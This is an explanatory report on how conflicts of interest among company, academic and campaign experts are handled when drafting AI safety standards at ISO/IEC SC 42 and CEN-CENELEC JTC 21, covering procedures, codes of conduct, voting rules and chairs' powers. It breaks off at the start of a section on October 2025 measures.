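# Conflict of interest rules for researchers who draft AI safety standards

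## How AI safety standards are written and what counts as a conflict of interest

An AI safety standard is a set of rules or advice on how developers should find, measure and reduce the risks of their AI systems. Most international standards come from two private bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their European counterparts are CEN and CENELEC. In the United States, a government agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), publishes guidance with a similar purpose. The EU also has a voluntary Code of Practice for companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Outside experts help write all of these documents, and many of them work for companies that will later have to follow them. Conflict of interest rules determine which ties these experts must disclose, when they must stand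 aside and which roles they may not hold.

### One word in a draft

A standard's text is written by a working group, a small group of experts who must choose between "shall" and "should" throughout the document. ISO/IEC (2021) define both words in the drafting rules that bind their committees. "Shall" marks a requirement, which a developer must meet to claim conformity with the standard. "Should" marks a recommendation, a course that the drafters think particularly suitable, without excluding others. Suppose a clause says that a developer "should" have an independent party test a model before release. A developer that does all its testing in-house can still claim conformity, but it could not if the clause said "shall".

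That difference matters to the drafter's employer because outside testers charge fees, need access to an unreleased model, and may delay a launch or find something the company would rather not have found. An expert from a testing firm has the opposite incentive, since "shall" would bring the firm customers. These incentives matter even if both experts are honest. The developer's expert may sincerely think that too few competent testers exist to justify a requirement, and may be right. But colleagues cannot easily tell that judgement from the employer's preference, and the expert may not be able to either.

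The drafting rules allow only requirements that someone can objectively verify, which excludes phrases such as "sufficiently strong". This is sensible, but it also gives a reluctant drafter a respectable reason to turn a requirement ("shall") into a recommendation ("should") wherever no agreed test method exists. Drafters may also legitimately weigh commercial considerations. ISO and IEC tell them to take current market conditions into account, and acknowledge a tension between what is technically feasible and what the market "is prepared to pay for".

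Provisions that use the weaker verb are not mandatory, but Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), writing for KAN, a German occupational safety body, warn that a judge could still decide that a company knew of them and had to observe them.

### From proposal to publication

The current edition of the ISO/IEC procedural rules (ISO/IEC, 2026) sets out the process a draft must follow. The voting members are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany. Those that commit to active work on a committee are called P-members.

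1. **Proposal.** A national body, another committee or one of a few other permitted proposers puts forward a new project, names a project leader and supplies a first draft or at least an outline. P-members normally have 12 weeks to vote. The project goes ahead if two-thirds of those voting approve and at least four or five of them, depending on the committee's size, nominate experts to do the work.
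2. **Working draft.** The experts write the text in a working group until they reach consensus.
3. **Comment.** The committee circulates the draft to its members, usually for eight weeks, and must respond to every comment. The chair then judges whether consensus exists.
4. **Vote.** All national bodies vote on an enquiry draft over 12 weeks. It passes if two-thirds of the P-members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions do not count, and neither do negative votes without technical comments. If the text then changes in substance, a final draft goes to a six-week vote with the same thresholds.
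5. **Publication.** ISO and IEC publish within six weeks. A project that has not reached the final-vote stage after 36 months lapses, unless it obtains a single extension of up to a year.

An individual expert has most influence in the first two steps. Whoever supplies the opening draft shapes what everyone else comments on, and the working group chooses the wording. National bodies can object later, but by then they are responding to an existing text, and in the final vote they can no longer make technical changes.

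ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition from "any important part of the concerned interests", so it does not require unanimity. The committee's leaders decide case by case who counts as a concerned interest. They may proceed despite an objection once they have tried in good faith to resolve it, though the objector can appeal.

CEN and CENELEC also work through technical committees and national members. *European standardization in flux* (Hennessy and Mügge, 2026) explains that they can adopt an ISO or IEC standard with or without amendments. When a standard is meant to support an EU law, the European Commission requests it at the start and decides at the end whether to give the finished text legal effect.

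### How a voluntary text acquires legal weight

A standard is not binding by itself, but a contract can make it binding between two parties, and a law can refer to it. The EU relies heavily on references in law. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, states in general terms what high-risk AI systems must achieve, such as an "appropriate level of accuracy". It leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the European Commission's request to support an EU law.

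Once the Commission cites such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it has a presumption of conformity. According to *Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, 2023), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, the authority that polices the market must then start by assuming that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The authority can still challenge the company, but has a harder case to make. Companies may comply in other ways, but without the presumption.

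In *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), the EU's highest court held that it could interpret a harmonised European standard even though a private body had written it. James Elliott Construction had built a youth facility in Dublin on crushed rock from Irish Asphalt. The floors and ceilings cracked, the building became unusable, and the repairs cost €1.5 million. An Irish court traced the damage to pyrite in the rock, whose sulphur content breached the Irish version of a harmonised standard. Ireland's Supreme Court then asked the EU court whether it had the power to interpret that standard. The judges held that a harmonised standard "forms part of EU law" because it determines whether a product gets the presumption, even though there are other ways to prove compliance. They added that the Commission initiates, manages and monitors the drafting.

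Under the construction directive in that case, member states could not impose additional requirements on products that met the standard. If the same logic holds elsewhere, drafters who write a weak safety clause make compliance easier for companies and can also stop a national regulator from requiring more. However, the Court also held that the standard did not bind the Irish courts on how a party had to prove a breach of contract.

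The second case concerned who may read these texts. Two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, and the Commission refused, citing commercial interests that included copyright. FRA's *CJEU Case C-588/21 P / Judgment* (2024) summarises the judgment, in which the Court found an overriding public interest in disclosure and annulled the refusal. CEN and CENELEC's *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024) stresses that the judgment left the standards under copyright.

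Lawyers disagree about the legal scope of the phrase "part of EU law". The *Legal opinion on the European system of harmonised standards* sets out the narrow view that the phrase in *James Elliott* concerns only the Court's power to answer questions from national courts. The 2024 judgment makes that view harder to defend, because the Court repeated the phrase in a case about access to documents, in which no national court had referred a question.

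On 19 October 2026 the Commission announced that it had cited EN 18286:2026, a standard on quality management for high-risk AI systems (Ingenieros.es, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, 2026). The legal duties for stand-alone high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027, after a 16-month postponement (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026).

### What a conflict of interest is

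ISO's own guidance, ISO 37009 *Conflict of interest in organizations* (2025), defines a conflict as a situation in which someone's personal or organisational interest can interfere with "the ability to act impartially in carrying out their duties". A personal interest belongs to an individual and may be financial, professional, family, religious or political. An organisational interest belongs to a body or a part of one. For example, an engineer's share options are a personal interest, and the employer's wish to avoid a costly test is an organisational one. A company expert may well have both in the same meeting.

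ISO also distinguishes between actual, potential and apparent conflicts. In an actual conflict, an interest can compromise impartiality now or could have done so in the past, as when a project leader edits the testing clause while working for a developer that would have to pay for the tests. A potential conflict has not yet arisen but could if nobody acts, as when an academic drafter starts to discuss a job with that developer. In an apparent or perceived conflict, an observer could reasonably suspect partiality although there is none. For example, a drafter may have sold all their shares before joining but still appear on an old list of shareholders. ISO considers apparent conflicts worth managing too, because mistrust is itself harmful.

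None of this implies wrongdoing. ISO notes that a conflict "is not in itself a problem", as long as the organisation identifies, assesses, resolves and monitors it. People can also have a conflict without knowing it, which is one reason not to rely on individual conscience.

The definition involves both an interest and a duty, and in standards work the duty is harder to identify. If a national body sends a company expert to explain what industry can accept, and the expert does so, it is not obvious that the expert has a duty of impartiality to compromise. By contrast, ISO/IEC require project leaders and committee chairs to act "in a purely international capacity", setting aside any national position, but that wording does not address their employers' positions.

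### Which interests matter, and whose

The list of conflicts of interest includes more than the company salaries that public debate tends to focus on, and it also covers universities and campaign groups. The table applies the list to the hypothetical testing clause.

| Interest | Who may hold it | How it could bear on "shall" or "should" |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | Staff of developers, testing firms and campaign groups | An employer that would buy the tests prefers "should"; one that would sell them prefers "shall" |
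| Shares and options | Present and former company staff, including some now at universities or charities | A costly requirement may lower the value of the holding, and the interest can outlast the job |
| Consultancy clients | Consultants, lawyers, academics | A client may gain influence while its name stays off the attendance list |
| Research grants | Mainly academics | A company funder may drop a critic; a grant for research on testing favours rules that call for more testing |
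| Computing credits | Academics, small non-profits | Free computing from a developer creates dependence although no money changes hands |
| Philanthropic funding | Campaign groups, think tanks, academics | A funder's view of AI risk may limit what the drafter can concede |
| Advocacy positions | Campaign groups, trade associations, academics | A group that has campaigned for compulsory testing will find contrary evidence awkward |

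Some of these interests matter more than others. A developer's employee may be judging a clause that would cost the employer millions, while a professor who receives some free computing has less at stake and can more easily find another supplier. Convictions are the hardest to write rules for. ISO's definition is broad enough to cover political and professional interests, but a rule that excluded everyone with a settled view on AI risk would exclude most people who know the subject. Asking drafters to state their advocacy positions seems more workable than disqualifying them for holding any.

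The number of company employees among the drafters also matters. Galvagna found in 2023 that they made up most of the experts in the working groups of JTC 21, the joint CEN and CENELEC committee on AI. This finding rests on few interviews, partly because the experts' names were generally not public. Lack of transparency is still a complaint, and the European Ombudsman raised it with the Commission in November 2026 in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

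### Two models: representation and independence

Standards bodies can handle conflicts of interest in two broad ways. In the representation model, experts openly represent their interests, and the process balances these against one another. In the independence model, only people without such interests may draft, and anyone else may only give evidence. EU lawmakers included both ideas in a single sentence of *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), the law on European standardisation. They wrote that standardisation is organised "by and for the stakeholders concerned" and that "independence from special interests" is one of its founding principles.

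One argument for including AI company employees in drafting standards is that some of the facts needed to write a good testing clause exist only inside those companies, such as how much access a tester requires and whether that access would make a model easier to steal. Legislators lack this expertise, which Hennessy and Mügge give as one of the main reasons legislators hand technical rules to standards bodies. Companies also have to implement the standards, and their engineers are well placed to notice a requirement that nobody could carry out and that would therefore protect nobody. Another argument is that everyone can allow for the interests of a participant whose employer is known, whereas it is harder to do so for a supposedly neutral expert with an undisclosed client.

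All of this depends on participation actually being balanced. Galvagna's interviewees said that civil society groups struggle with the hours required, the opacity of the process and the dominance of industry voices. Few charities can pay someone to attend every meeting for three years, as a company can. The EU regulation obliges European standards bodies to encourage wide participation, but does not give participants a vote.

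The case for independence is that if a standard helps to decide who has complied with the law, the people subject to that law have a poor claim to write it. Many of the choices are also not purely technical. Hennessy and Mügge ask how much residual bias in an algorithm is acceptable, and knowing how the algorithm works does not settle that. Defenders of independence can also accept nearly all of the argument from developers' knowledge, since it shows that drafters must hear from developers but not that developers must write the standards themselves.

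The best reply is that witnesses answer only the questions they are asked. An independent drafter who has never run a large model may not know which question would expose the flaw in a clause, and a company has little reason to volunteer the answer. Independent specialists are also scarce, because the field is young and companies employ many of its specialists and fund some of the rest. The choice between the approaches therefore depends largely on two factual questions: whether outsiders can get the knowledge they need without handing over the drafting, and whether the other interests represented are strong enough to push back.

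Institutions often mix independence with representation. The EU's Code of Practice combined independent chairs with company input. The AI Act's Advisory Forum, which advises on the law, leans towards representation. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Forum's members elected one co-chair for commercial views and one for non-commercial views in November.

Four tools recur in both models:

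- **Disclosure** means telling a committee or the public about employers, clients, funding, shares or other interests. It costs little, but it only helps if somebody reads the declarations and can act on them.
- **Recusal** means staying out of a discussion, a drafting task or a vote because of an interest. In a small working group it may remove the one person who understands the clause.
- **A cooling-off period** is a fixed time after leaving a job during which a person may not take certain roles or deal with certain matters. It addresses loyalty to a past employer and hopes of a future one, which a declaration of current employment would miss.
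- **A balance rule** limits the share of seats or votes that one category of interest may hold. Its effect depends on how the committee draws the categories, and a professor whose laboratory runs on a developer's computing credits could plausibly sit in either of two.

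## ISO and IEC rules for company experts on the international AI committee

ISO and IEC write their AI standards in a joint subcommittee, SC 42, which they set up in 2017 under JTC 1, their joint committee on information technology. National bodies hold the votes, so the committee formally balances countries against one another, but the experts who write the text are supposed to speak for themselves. Employers have no formal role, although they pay many of the participants.

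Nobody has published a count of the company experts on SC 42, the international AI committee. For its report *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, relied on interviewees who described the international level as almost exclusively Big Tech. The most recent figures the group could find come from a 2004 study of ISO standards in general, in which industry and consultants made up half the participants and NGOs 3 per cent. That study predates SC 42 by 13 years, so the committee's share of company experts remains uncertain.

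The procedural rules are in Part 1 of the ISO/IEC Directives. Rossi (2026) told ISO's committees in *Upcoming Publication of a Single Aligned Edition of the ISO/IEC Directives* that a new edition would take effect on 5 October 2026 and replace the separate supplements of ISO, IEC and JTC 1. Under this edition, every project must belong to a working group, so membership of those groups matters more.

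### How a company researcher gets in

A company cannot join SC 42. Its researcher needs a nomination, usually from a national body. The AI company UMNAI, for example, announced that the Malta Competition and Consumer Affairs Authority had appointed Angelo Dalli as "a national expert and representative" at SC 42. (The word "representative" suits a delegate to the full committee. It does not suit an expert in a working group, for reasons that follow.)

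When SC 42 creates a working group, it invites its active members to appoint experts within six weeks. ISO and IEC keep a register of each group's experts. Only registered experts may take part, though the convenor, who leads the group, can invite a guest to at most two meetings. The committee may cap the number of experts from each country. The Directives' clause on working groups sets no cap per employer, so a multinational can seek nominations in every country where it has staff.

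The other way for company experts to take part in SC 42 is through a liaison organisation, an outside body that contributes to the committee's work but cannot vote. Liaison organisations must be non-profit, so trade associations and industrial consortia can qualify but developers cannot. Category A organisations work with the whole committee and can propose new standards, and their experts can lead working groups. Category C organisations join one working group and cannot lead it. ISO lists 26 category A liaisons for SC 42, including MLCommons, a consortium that produces AI benchmarks, the Partnership on AI, Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation. Its three category C liaisons include the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the TIC Council, which represents testing and certification firms. Admission requires a two-thirds majority of the active national bodies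 that vote, so a campaign group needs approval from the national bodies whose drafts it wants to criticise.

National bodies then comment and vote on the finished draft. ISO and IEC make them responsible for "taking account of all relevant interests at their national level" but leave the method to them. The clauses on working groups and voting do not prevent a company expert who wrote part of the draft from helping to decide their country's vote on it. In the United States, SMPTE's 2025 speaker profile *Rohit Israni* lists Israni as chair of the committee responsible for American participation in SC 42, founder and chief executive of the AI company Certient AI, and a former Intel employee. This does not show that any American vote followed a company's wishes, but such overlap makes a national vote a weaker check on company drafting than the formal process suggests.

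### The capacity in which each person acts

The 2026 Directives assign a formal capacity to each role.

| Role | Who appoints | Capacity | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert from a national body or category A liaison | The nominating body | "in a personal capacity" | Must be on the group's register |
| Representative of a category C liaison | The liaison organisation | Official representative of that organisation | Cannot be convenor or project leader |
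| Project leader or project editor | The committee | "in a purely international capacity" | An editor follows the group's instructions |
| Convenor | The committee, with the national body or liaison confirming | "in a purely international capacity" | Three-year terms, renewable without limit |
| Chair of SC 42 | The secretariat nominates and JTC 1 approves | "in a purely international capacity" | No vote; nine years in total |

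Experts act in a personal capacity "and not as the official representative" of the body that nominated them. The sentence mentions only the nominating body, though most readers would take "personal" to exclude an employer's instructions too. ISO/IEC require convenors, project leaders and chairs to put aside only national positions. If an NVIDIA employee nominated by the United States becomes a convenor, that person must put aside the American position, but whether they also put aside NVIDIA's is left to their conscience and the codes of conduct.

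As a result, campaigners in category C are more open about whom they speak for than company experts have to be. A lawyer from a non-profit group attends as its official representative and may present only the group's views, while an engineer employed by a developer attends as an individual.

Convenors matter most here because working groups proceed by consensus and, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, convenors judge when the group has reached it. It says that in January 2025 the convenors in SC 42 included employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA and a consultant who had spent 17 years at Microsoft. The Directives partly support the claim about convenors' power. The convenor reports the group's recommendations to the committee, and the convenor or project leader can propose skipping the stage at which national bodies comment on a committee draft. The new edition requires an open call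 for candidates before every appointment or reappointment, so outsiders can stand, but an incumbent can still be reappointed indefinitely.

### What the codes of conduct require

Because SC 42 is a joint committee, the Directives require its members to comply with both the ISO code and the IEC code. ISO adopted its Code of Ethics and Conduct in February 2023. According to KAN's *ISO adopts new Code of Ethics and Conduct*, the code took effect immediately and replaced three older codes, including the one for technical work.

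Principle 6 of the ISO code requires participants to disclose actual and potential conflicts of interest immediately. Conflicts must then be "addressed through the appropriate mechanisms", which does not specify who has to act or how. The wording does not cover apparent conflicts, although ISO's later guidance standard on conflicts of interest treats them as worth managing.

It is also unclear whether an ordinary job counts as a conflict that experts must declare. On any normal reading, an engineer at an AI developer who helps write a testing clause has at least a potential conflict. If ordinary jobs count, much of a working group would have to make a declaration at the first meeting, and colleagues would learn little from the declarations that they could not find on LinkedIn. If ordinary jobs do not count, the rule covers only less visible ties, such as shareholdings and undisclosed clients.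 Both readings are defensible, so an expert who wants to comply has to guess which one applies.

Principle 2 makes the guess harder because it asks participants both to represent their constituencies and to keep professional interests from influencing them. The developer's expert in the earlier example thinks that too few competent testers exist to make outside testing compulsory. If the expert's constituency is the AI industry, saying so represents that constituency. But it also suits the expert's employer, so the same remark can satisfy one half of the principle and breach the other.

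The two halves can be reconciled in several ways:

- The constituency could be the country, with the expert passing on a view that the national committee has already agreed. But the Directives deny that experts officially represent their national bodies.
- The ban could cover only private gain, such as a bonus or share options, and leave the employer's interest alone. That strains the word "professional".
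- Ordinary experts could represent interests while convenors and project leaders stay neutral. This seems the most sensible arrangement, and many committees may well work like this, but ISO applies its code to all participants alike.

Under any of these readings, an expert who honestly presents industry's concerns can still act improperly, for instance by hiding a test result that weakens the argument.

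The IEC adds little to ISO's rules. ISO/IEC's *ISO & IEC Codes of Conduct*, a one-page summary of the principles common to both codes, tells participants to declare actual and potential conflicts "and manage them appropriately". It omits the word "immediately", which ISO uses, and seems to make the person with the conflict responsible for managing it. The summary also includes a duty to "promote and enable all voices to be heard", which a company expert could cite to defend speaking up for industry.

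### What happens after a declaration

If the developer's expert tells the working group at its first meeting that the employer would have to pay for the tests in the draft clause, the expert has complied with Principle 6. ISO's guidance on its code (ISO, 2020) deals only with breaches, so it does not cover what happens after the declaration. It has no rule on who should receive a declaration, whether anyone must record it, or whether other experts or the public may see it. It also does not give a convenor or anyone else the power to order recusal. The guidance is marked as a 2020 version but uses the current code's name, and ISO's technical management board, which oversees the committees, had it among its papers in March 2023.

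ISO requires every committee and working group meeting to begin with a reminder of the code. That would be a natural time to collect declarations of interest. A convenor could ask for them, or ask an expert to sit out a discussion, but the expert would be free to decline either request.

Sanctions are possible only if someone alleges a breach, such as a failure to disclose. The complainant must first try to settle the matter informally, normally by talking to the person concerned. If that fails, the complainant's national body contacts the accused expert's national body, which can send the expert for training, suspend the expert until the training is complete, replace the expert or withdraw its support. If the accused is a convenor or project leader, the national bodies and the committee's leaders decide together.

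As a last resort, a national body can take the case to the technical management board. The board can remove an individual from a committee or working group for at least a year. It can also reduce a national body to observer status for a year if that body condones the breach or refuses to act. The accused has a right to respond and can appeal.

These penalties are serious, and the threat to a whole country's status gives national bodies a reason to police their own experts. The procedure still has two weaknesses. First, the body that chose the expert makes the first decision, and in Europe companies pay membership fees to such bodies, as Camille Dornier, formerly of the European consumer organisation BEUC, explained to Corporate Europe Observatory. Second, cases are confidential, although complainants cannot be anonymous. ISO restricts the case documents to those who need to know, which protects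 people from false accusations but also prevents outsiders from finding out whether ISO has ever sanctioned anyone for an undisclosed conflict.

ISO and IEC do regulate one commercial interest, patents, in detail. Anyone who helps to prepare a standard must alert the committee to any relevant patent they become aware of, at any stage. The proposer must then ask the patent holder for a statement that it will negotiate licences on reasonable terms, and ISO and IEC file the statement in a registry. They cannot publish the standard without this statement unless their governing boards allow an exception. There is therefore a clear procedure for an expert whose employer owns a patent on a testing method, but not for one whose employer wants to avoid the test. Patents are easier to define than loyalties, which explains some of the difference. But ISO and IEC could name someone to receive declarations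 of interest, and keep a list of them, without a perfect definition.

In its 2025 guidance on conflicts of interest, ISO recommends a fuller system than it uses for its own committees. The guidance is for organisations of every type, including non-profits, and its draft had a separate section on disclosure. It is voluntary, so ISO breaks no rule by doing less in its committees.

### Who chairs SC 42

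ISO lists Wael Diab as chair of SC 42 until the end of 2027, and the American standards institute ANSI administers the committee as its secretariat. JTC 1 first appointed him in the 2017 resolution that created SC 42. If he has served without a break, he will have been chair for about ten years by the end of the term, but the Directives allow nine. This may be allowed, because ISO and IEC can authorise exceptions and some of the new rules have transition arrangements.

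Diab's employer is harder to establish. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) states that the vice president of Futurewei, Huawei's research arm, chairs the committee. An undated biography from the IIC, an industry consortium for connected devices, also describes Diab as a Futurewei vice president, in charge of AI standardisation and strategy. ISO's page lists no employer. The OECD's profile *Wael Diab* classes him as "Intergovernmental", which fits the post of chair better than a company job. The evidence supports the claim that he worked for Futurewei while chairing SC 42, but not that he still does in December 2026.

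Critics may worry about the influence of a large AI company on the process, or about the influence of China. *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* (2023) describes how often Western debate has turned to Chinese companies, particularly Huawei, in the leadership of standards bodies. The neutrality rule addresses neither worry well, because JTC 1 recorded Diab as an American appointee and the national position he had to give up was therefore that of the United States.

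Defenders of the arrangement can reply that a chair neither votes nor writes the text. Under the Directives, a chair has no vote and cannot serve as a national delegate in the same committee. The Directives also largely support the point about drafting, since they assign that work to project leaders, editors and working groups.

But a chair has other powers. ISO and IEC leave the judgement of whether consensus exists "entirely with the leadership", and the chair decides when a draft is ready for the national vote. The chair, the secretariat and the project leader or convenor can together skip the comment stage, which ISO and IEC call the principal stage for considering national comments. After the vote, the chair decides whether to publish the draft, hold another vote or do another round of work, within limits that depend on the result.

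A chair who wanted to help an employer could use these powers to hurry a favourable draft or to treat an objection as too minor to delay the work. National bodies have some protection, because any two active members who disagree with the chair's decision after the vote can force a discussion at a meeting, and an objector can appeal. Corporate Europe Observatory criticises Diab's role as chair but does not identify a decision in which he favoured Huawei.

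The same question will soon arise at JTC 1, the parent committee of SC 42. In November 2025 JTC 1 chose Laura Lindsay as its chair for 2027 to 2029, subject to approval by ISO and IEC. *EB*, a page on the executive board of INCITS, the American body that feeds into JTC 1, listed her in 2024 as the board's chair and a Microsoft employee. JTC 1's members approve the chairs of SC 42, so if Diab completes his term, they will probably choose his successor while she presides, though she will have no vote.

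## How CEN and CENELEC choose and regulate the experts who draft EU AI standards

JTC 21 works much like SC 42, its international counterpart, but its standards matter more to companies that sell AI in Europe because they can bring a presumption of conformity. CEN and CENELEC set up the committee in 2021, and Danish Standards, Denmark's national body, runs its secretariat, according to CEN-CENELEC.

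### From a company to a working group

An AI developer with an office in Copenhagen that wants one of its engineers to help write these standards cannot join JTC 21, whose members are national bodies. It can instead pay for a seat on a Danish committee. Danish Standards' *Rules for Participation in Standardization Committees* allows anyone to take part. Whoever pays for the seat names the person who fills it and can replace that person at any time during the membership. Members cover the cost of their own travel and time.

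Other countries have similar committees. For example, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists a German national committee that handles the quality management standard drafted by JTC 21's Working Group 2.

The Danish committee discusses drafts and recommends how Denmark should vote. Danish Standards appoints its members to European working groups and informs the committee, but it seeks the committee's agreement if seats are limited.

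Once appointed, the engineer serves "in a personal capacity" under CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026), the rules for technical work. Experts should know their country's position, so that national bodies are less likely to reject the draft later. Danish Standards also expects its experts not to contradict the consensus of the Danish committee. It says they do not represent Danish Standards but are appointed because of "their knowledge and interests". "Interests" may only mean the subjects they care about, but if it means a stake in the outcome, Danish Standards treats the employer's stake as a reason to appoint the engineer.

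Delegates to JTC 21's full meetings, by contrast, present a national point of view, which the national body must base on all the interests affected. Each country should send no more than three delegates.

### One employer, several countries

CEN and CENELEC have members in 34 countries. As in SC 42, the clause on working groups doesn't limit the number of experts per employer, and Danish Standards allows a payer to hold several memberships. A developer with offices in Copenhagen, Berlin and Paris can therefore seek seats on three national committees, nominations from three national bodies and a say in three national votes without breaking any rule. CEN-CENELEC's *Business Plan for JTC 21* (2022) lists the groups the committee wanted to reach, including consumers, NGOs and academics, but has no balance rule.

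Trade unions cannot match that reach. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) can send experts to working groups but has no vote. In slides for a January 2026 event, published by CEN-CENELEC (2026), ETUC said that the national bodies vote and that "we do not have 34 experts". It described its right to give an opinion on a draft as "nice to have", with "limited teeth". Non-profit groups can also take part through national bodies, and SaferAI attended JTC 21's November 2025 meeting as part of a national delegation. But a group that wanted influence in ten countries would need people and time in all ten, and would often have to pay fees in each.

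Companies can also work through a European trade association, which may appoint experts to working groups if it has observer status on the committee.

A consultancy can pay for its own seat like any other firm. A developer can also pay for a seat and name a consultant to fill it, since the Danish rules do not require the person to be the payer's employee. This second arrangement is fairly transparent, at least in Denmark, where the names of participating firms are public. When a consultancy pays for its own seat, its name appears but its clients' names do not.

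The Danish rules mention conflicts of interest only once. They require a member who asks the committee a question about a standard on behalf of an outsider to say so, "to avoid any conflict of interest". They do not require the same disclosure from a consultant who proposes weaker wording on behalf of a client.

### What the code of conduct covers

The European Commission reports that CEN and CENELEC present their code of conduct at the start of every standardisation meeting. Their *Code of Conduct for delegates, experts and observers* has seven points.

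| Point | What participants must do | Bearing on a company expert |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Net benefit | Work for the benefit of the European community and not hinder standards | Stalling a clause to protect an employer could be a breach; arguing for weaker wording probably is not |
| 2. Consensus and governance | Uphold principles that include transparency, openness and impartiality | Gives no instructions for an expert who has an interest |
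| 3. Purpose and scope | Commit to a clear scope and plan | Little |
| 4. Participation | Take an active part and contribute through official procedures | A text agreed privately between companies must still go through the working group |
| 5. Disputes | Raise disputes promptly and follow the agreed process | A colleague could raise a conflict of interest, but there is no special procedure for it |
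| 6. Ethics | Act in good faith and avoid "collusive, anticompetitive or dominant behaviour" | The closest the code comes to a rule on conflicts |
| 7. Respect | Accept decisions, let everyone be heard and protect other participants' identities | Limits what colleagues can repeat outside |

None of the code's seven points requires an expert to declare an employer, client or shareholding. The code does refer participants to separate policies on competition law, copyright and, as at ISO and IEC, patents.

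"Dominant behaviour" could be a term from competition law, since it follows "collusive" and "anticompetitive", or it could mean overbearing conduct in meetings. Read broadly, it might cover a company that fills a working group with its own staff, but CEN and CENELEC set no threshold, so a convenor would have to decide when participation had become domination. Neither meaning would cover a consultant who behaves courteously but doesn't disclose a client.

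The rule on identities in point 7 is narrower than critics sometimes suggest. Without consent, participants may not reveal who other participants are, or whom they work for, "when using information received but not included in official minutes". If the developer's engineer argues against compulsory testing and the minutes do not record it, a consumer expert who heard the argument may describe it in public but not attribute it. The rule has a respectable purpose, because engineers may speak more frankly, and even disagree with their employers, if they will not be named. It does not prevent experts from naming their own employers, or CEN and CENELEC from publishing a list of participants.

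They have not put that information even on their internal platform. The European Commission, whose officials have access to it, found that it shows which national body appointed each expert and no other affiliation. Colleagues may learn more from introductions and conversation, but that depends on what each expert chooses to say. (Corporate Europe Observatory has taken the secrecy to the European Ombudsman.)

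Enforcement is also weaker than at ISO, which can remove an individual from a committee for at least a year. Under the CEN-CENELEC code, the chair or convenor first reminds the offender of the rules. If the behaviour recurs, they inform the body that appointed the offender. The code provides for no further steps, though in Denmark the appointing body could exclude the person from its committees.

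CEN and CENELEC used stricter terms for people working on the two organisations' own corporate strategy. Their *Strategy 2030 Project Code of Conduct*, which each participant signs by name, commits participants to drop "any national and company positions", declare actual and potential conflicts of interest, and manage those conflicts appropriately.

People on the strategy project are supposed to pursue the interests of CEN and CENELEC, whereas a technical committee needs experts who know what their industries can do. This difference justifies letting the engineer keep a company position, but it does not explain why the engineer need not declare it.

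### Impartiality, consensus and voting

The Internal Regulations require the chair and secretary of JTC 21 to "maintain strict impartiality", set aside their national point of view and not vote. This requirement seems broader than the ISO and IEC wording, which covers only national positions, and could reasonably extend to an employer's interests too.

The clause on working groups places no such duty on convenors, who work more closely on the text. It makes them responsible for "the proper conduct of the work". They serve terms of up to six years, with possible three-year extensions. The same regulations require strict impartiality from the convenors of CENELEC's special task forces, so suitable wording already existed. The convenor of Working Group 2, which drafts the standards on risk management and quality management, comes from Small Business Standards, an association for smaller firms.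 Those firms also have a commercial interest in cheap compliance, though it is not always the same as a large developer's.

The rules on committees, working groups and voting do not provide for recusal. As at ISO and IEC, an expert may help to write a draft and then advise on the country's vote. The main safeguard is that other people also take part at each stage:

- **Consensus.** The chair of JTC 21 decides whether a draft has enough agreement to go forward. If that remains in doubt, the national members can decide by majority, and the committee must record any sustained opposition.
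- **Enquiry.** The draft goes out for public comment and a first national vote, normally for 12 weeks. The working group may help to answer the comments, but JTC 21 must approve the answers.
- **Formal Vote.** National bodies vote on the final text over eight weeks. They must justify a negative vote, and only in exceptional cases can the technical content still change.

To pass either vote, a standard handled by CEN needs the approval of 55 per cent of the members voting, which is 19 if all 34 vote. The approving members' countries must also have at least 65 per cent of the population of all the countries voting. CENELEC uses a simple majority and a 71 per cent weighted threshold. CEN also counts the votes of one class of members, called "blue-type", separately, and can adopt a standard on their votes even if the full count fails.

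The population test lets a few large countries defeat a draft that most members support. A company that wanted to stop a clause would therefore gain more from a persuasive expert on the German committee than from one on the Maltese committee. While a ballot is open, the rules forbid formally discussing the document in official meetings or circulating positions through official IT tools, but they do not prevent an employer from emailing a briefing to staff who sit on several national committees.

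### What Danish Standards adds

Danish Standards runs the JTC 21 secretariat, but its participation rules apply only to its own committees, so they do not bind a German or French expert in a JTC 21 working group.

The rules list impartiality among their subjects but cover it only briefly. They provide that participation is open to everyone and refer readers to a web page on impartiality "in relation to procurement". That phrase presumably refers to whether a company that helped write a standard may later bid for a public contract that relies on it, which is a separate problem from the company's influence on the standard.

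In other respects the Danish rules go further than the European ones. Danish Standards publishes which companies and organisations take part, and may name individuals if they consent. Committee chairs are usually chosen from the members and must act neutrally. If a committee fails to agree, or its position conflicts with the public interest, Danish Standards makes the final decision. It could therefore overrule a committee full of company experts, but only if it noticed the problem and was willing to displease members, who pay to take part.

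Danish members must also comply with "the international codes of conduct", and the rules link this phrase to an ISO publication. If the phrase means ISO's Code of Ethics and Conduct, Danish members must disclose conflicts of interest, which the CEN-CENELEC code does not require. Two engineers from the same developer could then have different disclosure duties in the same JTC 21 working group, depending on which country nominated them.

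### The exceptional measures of October 2025

By autumn 2025 the AI standards were badly late. At a meeting on 14–16 October, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted two measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025).

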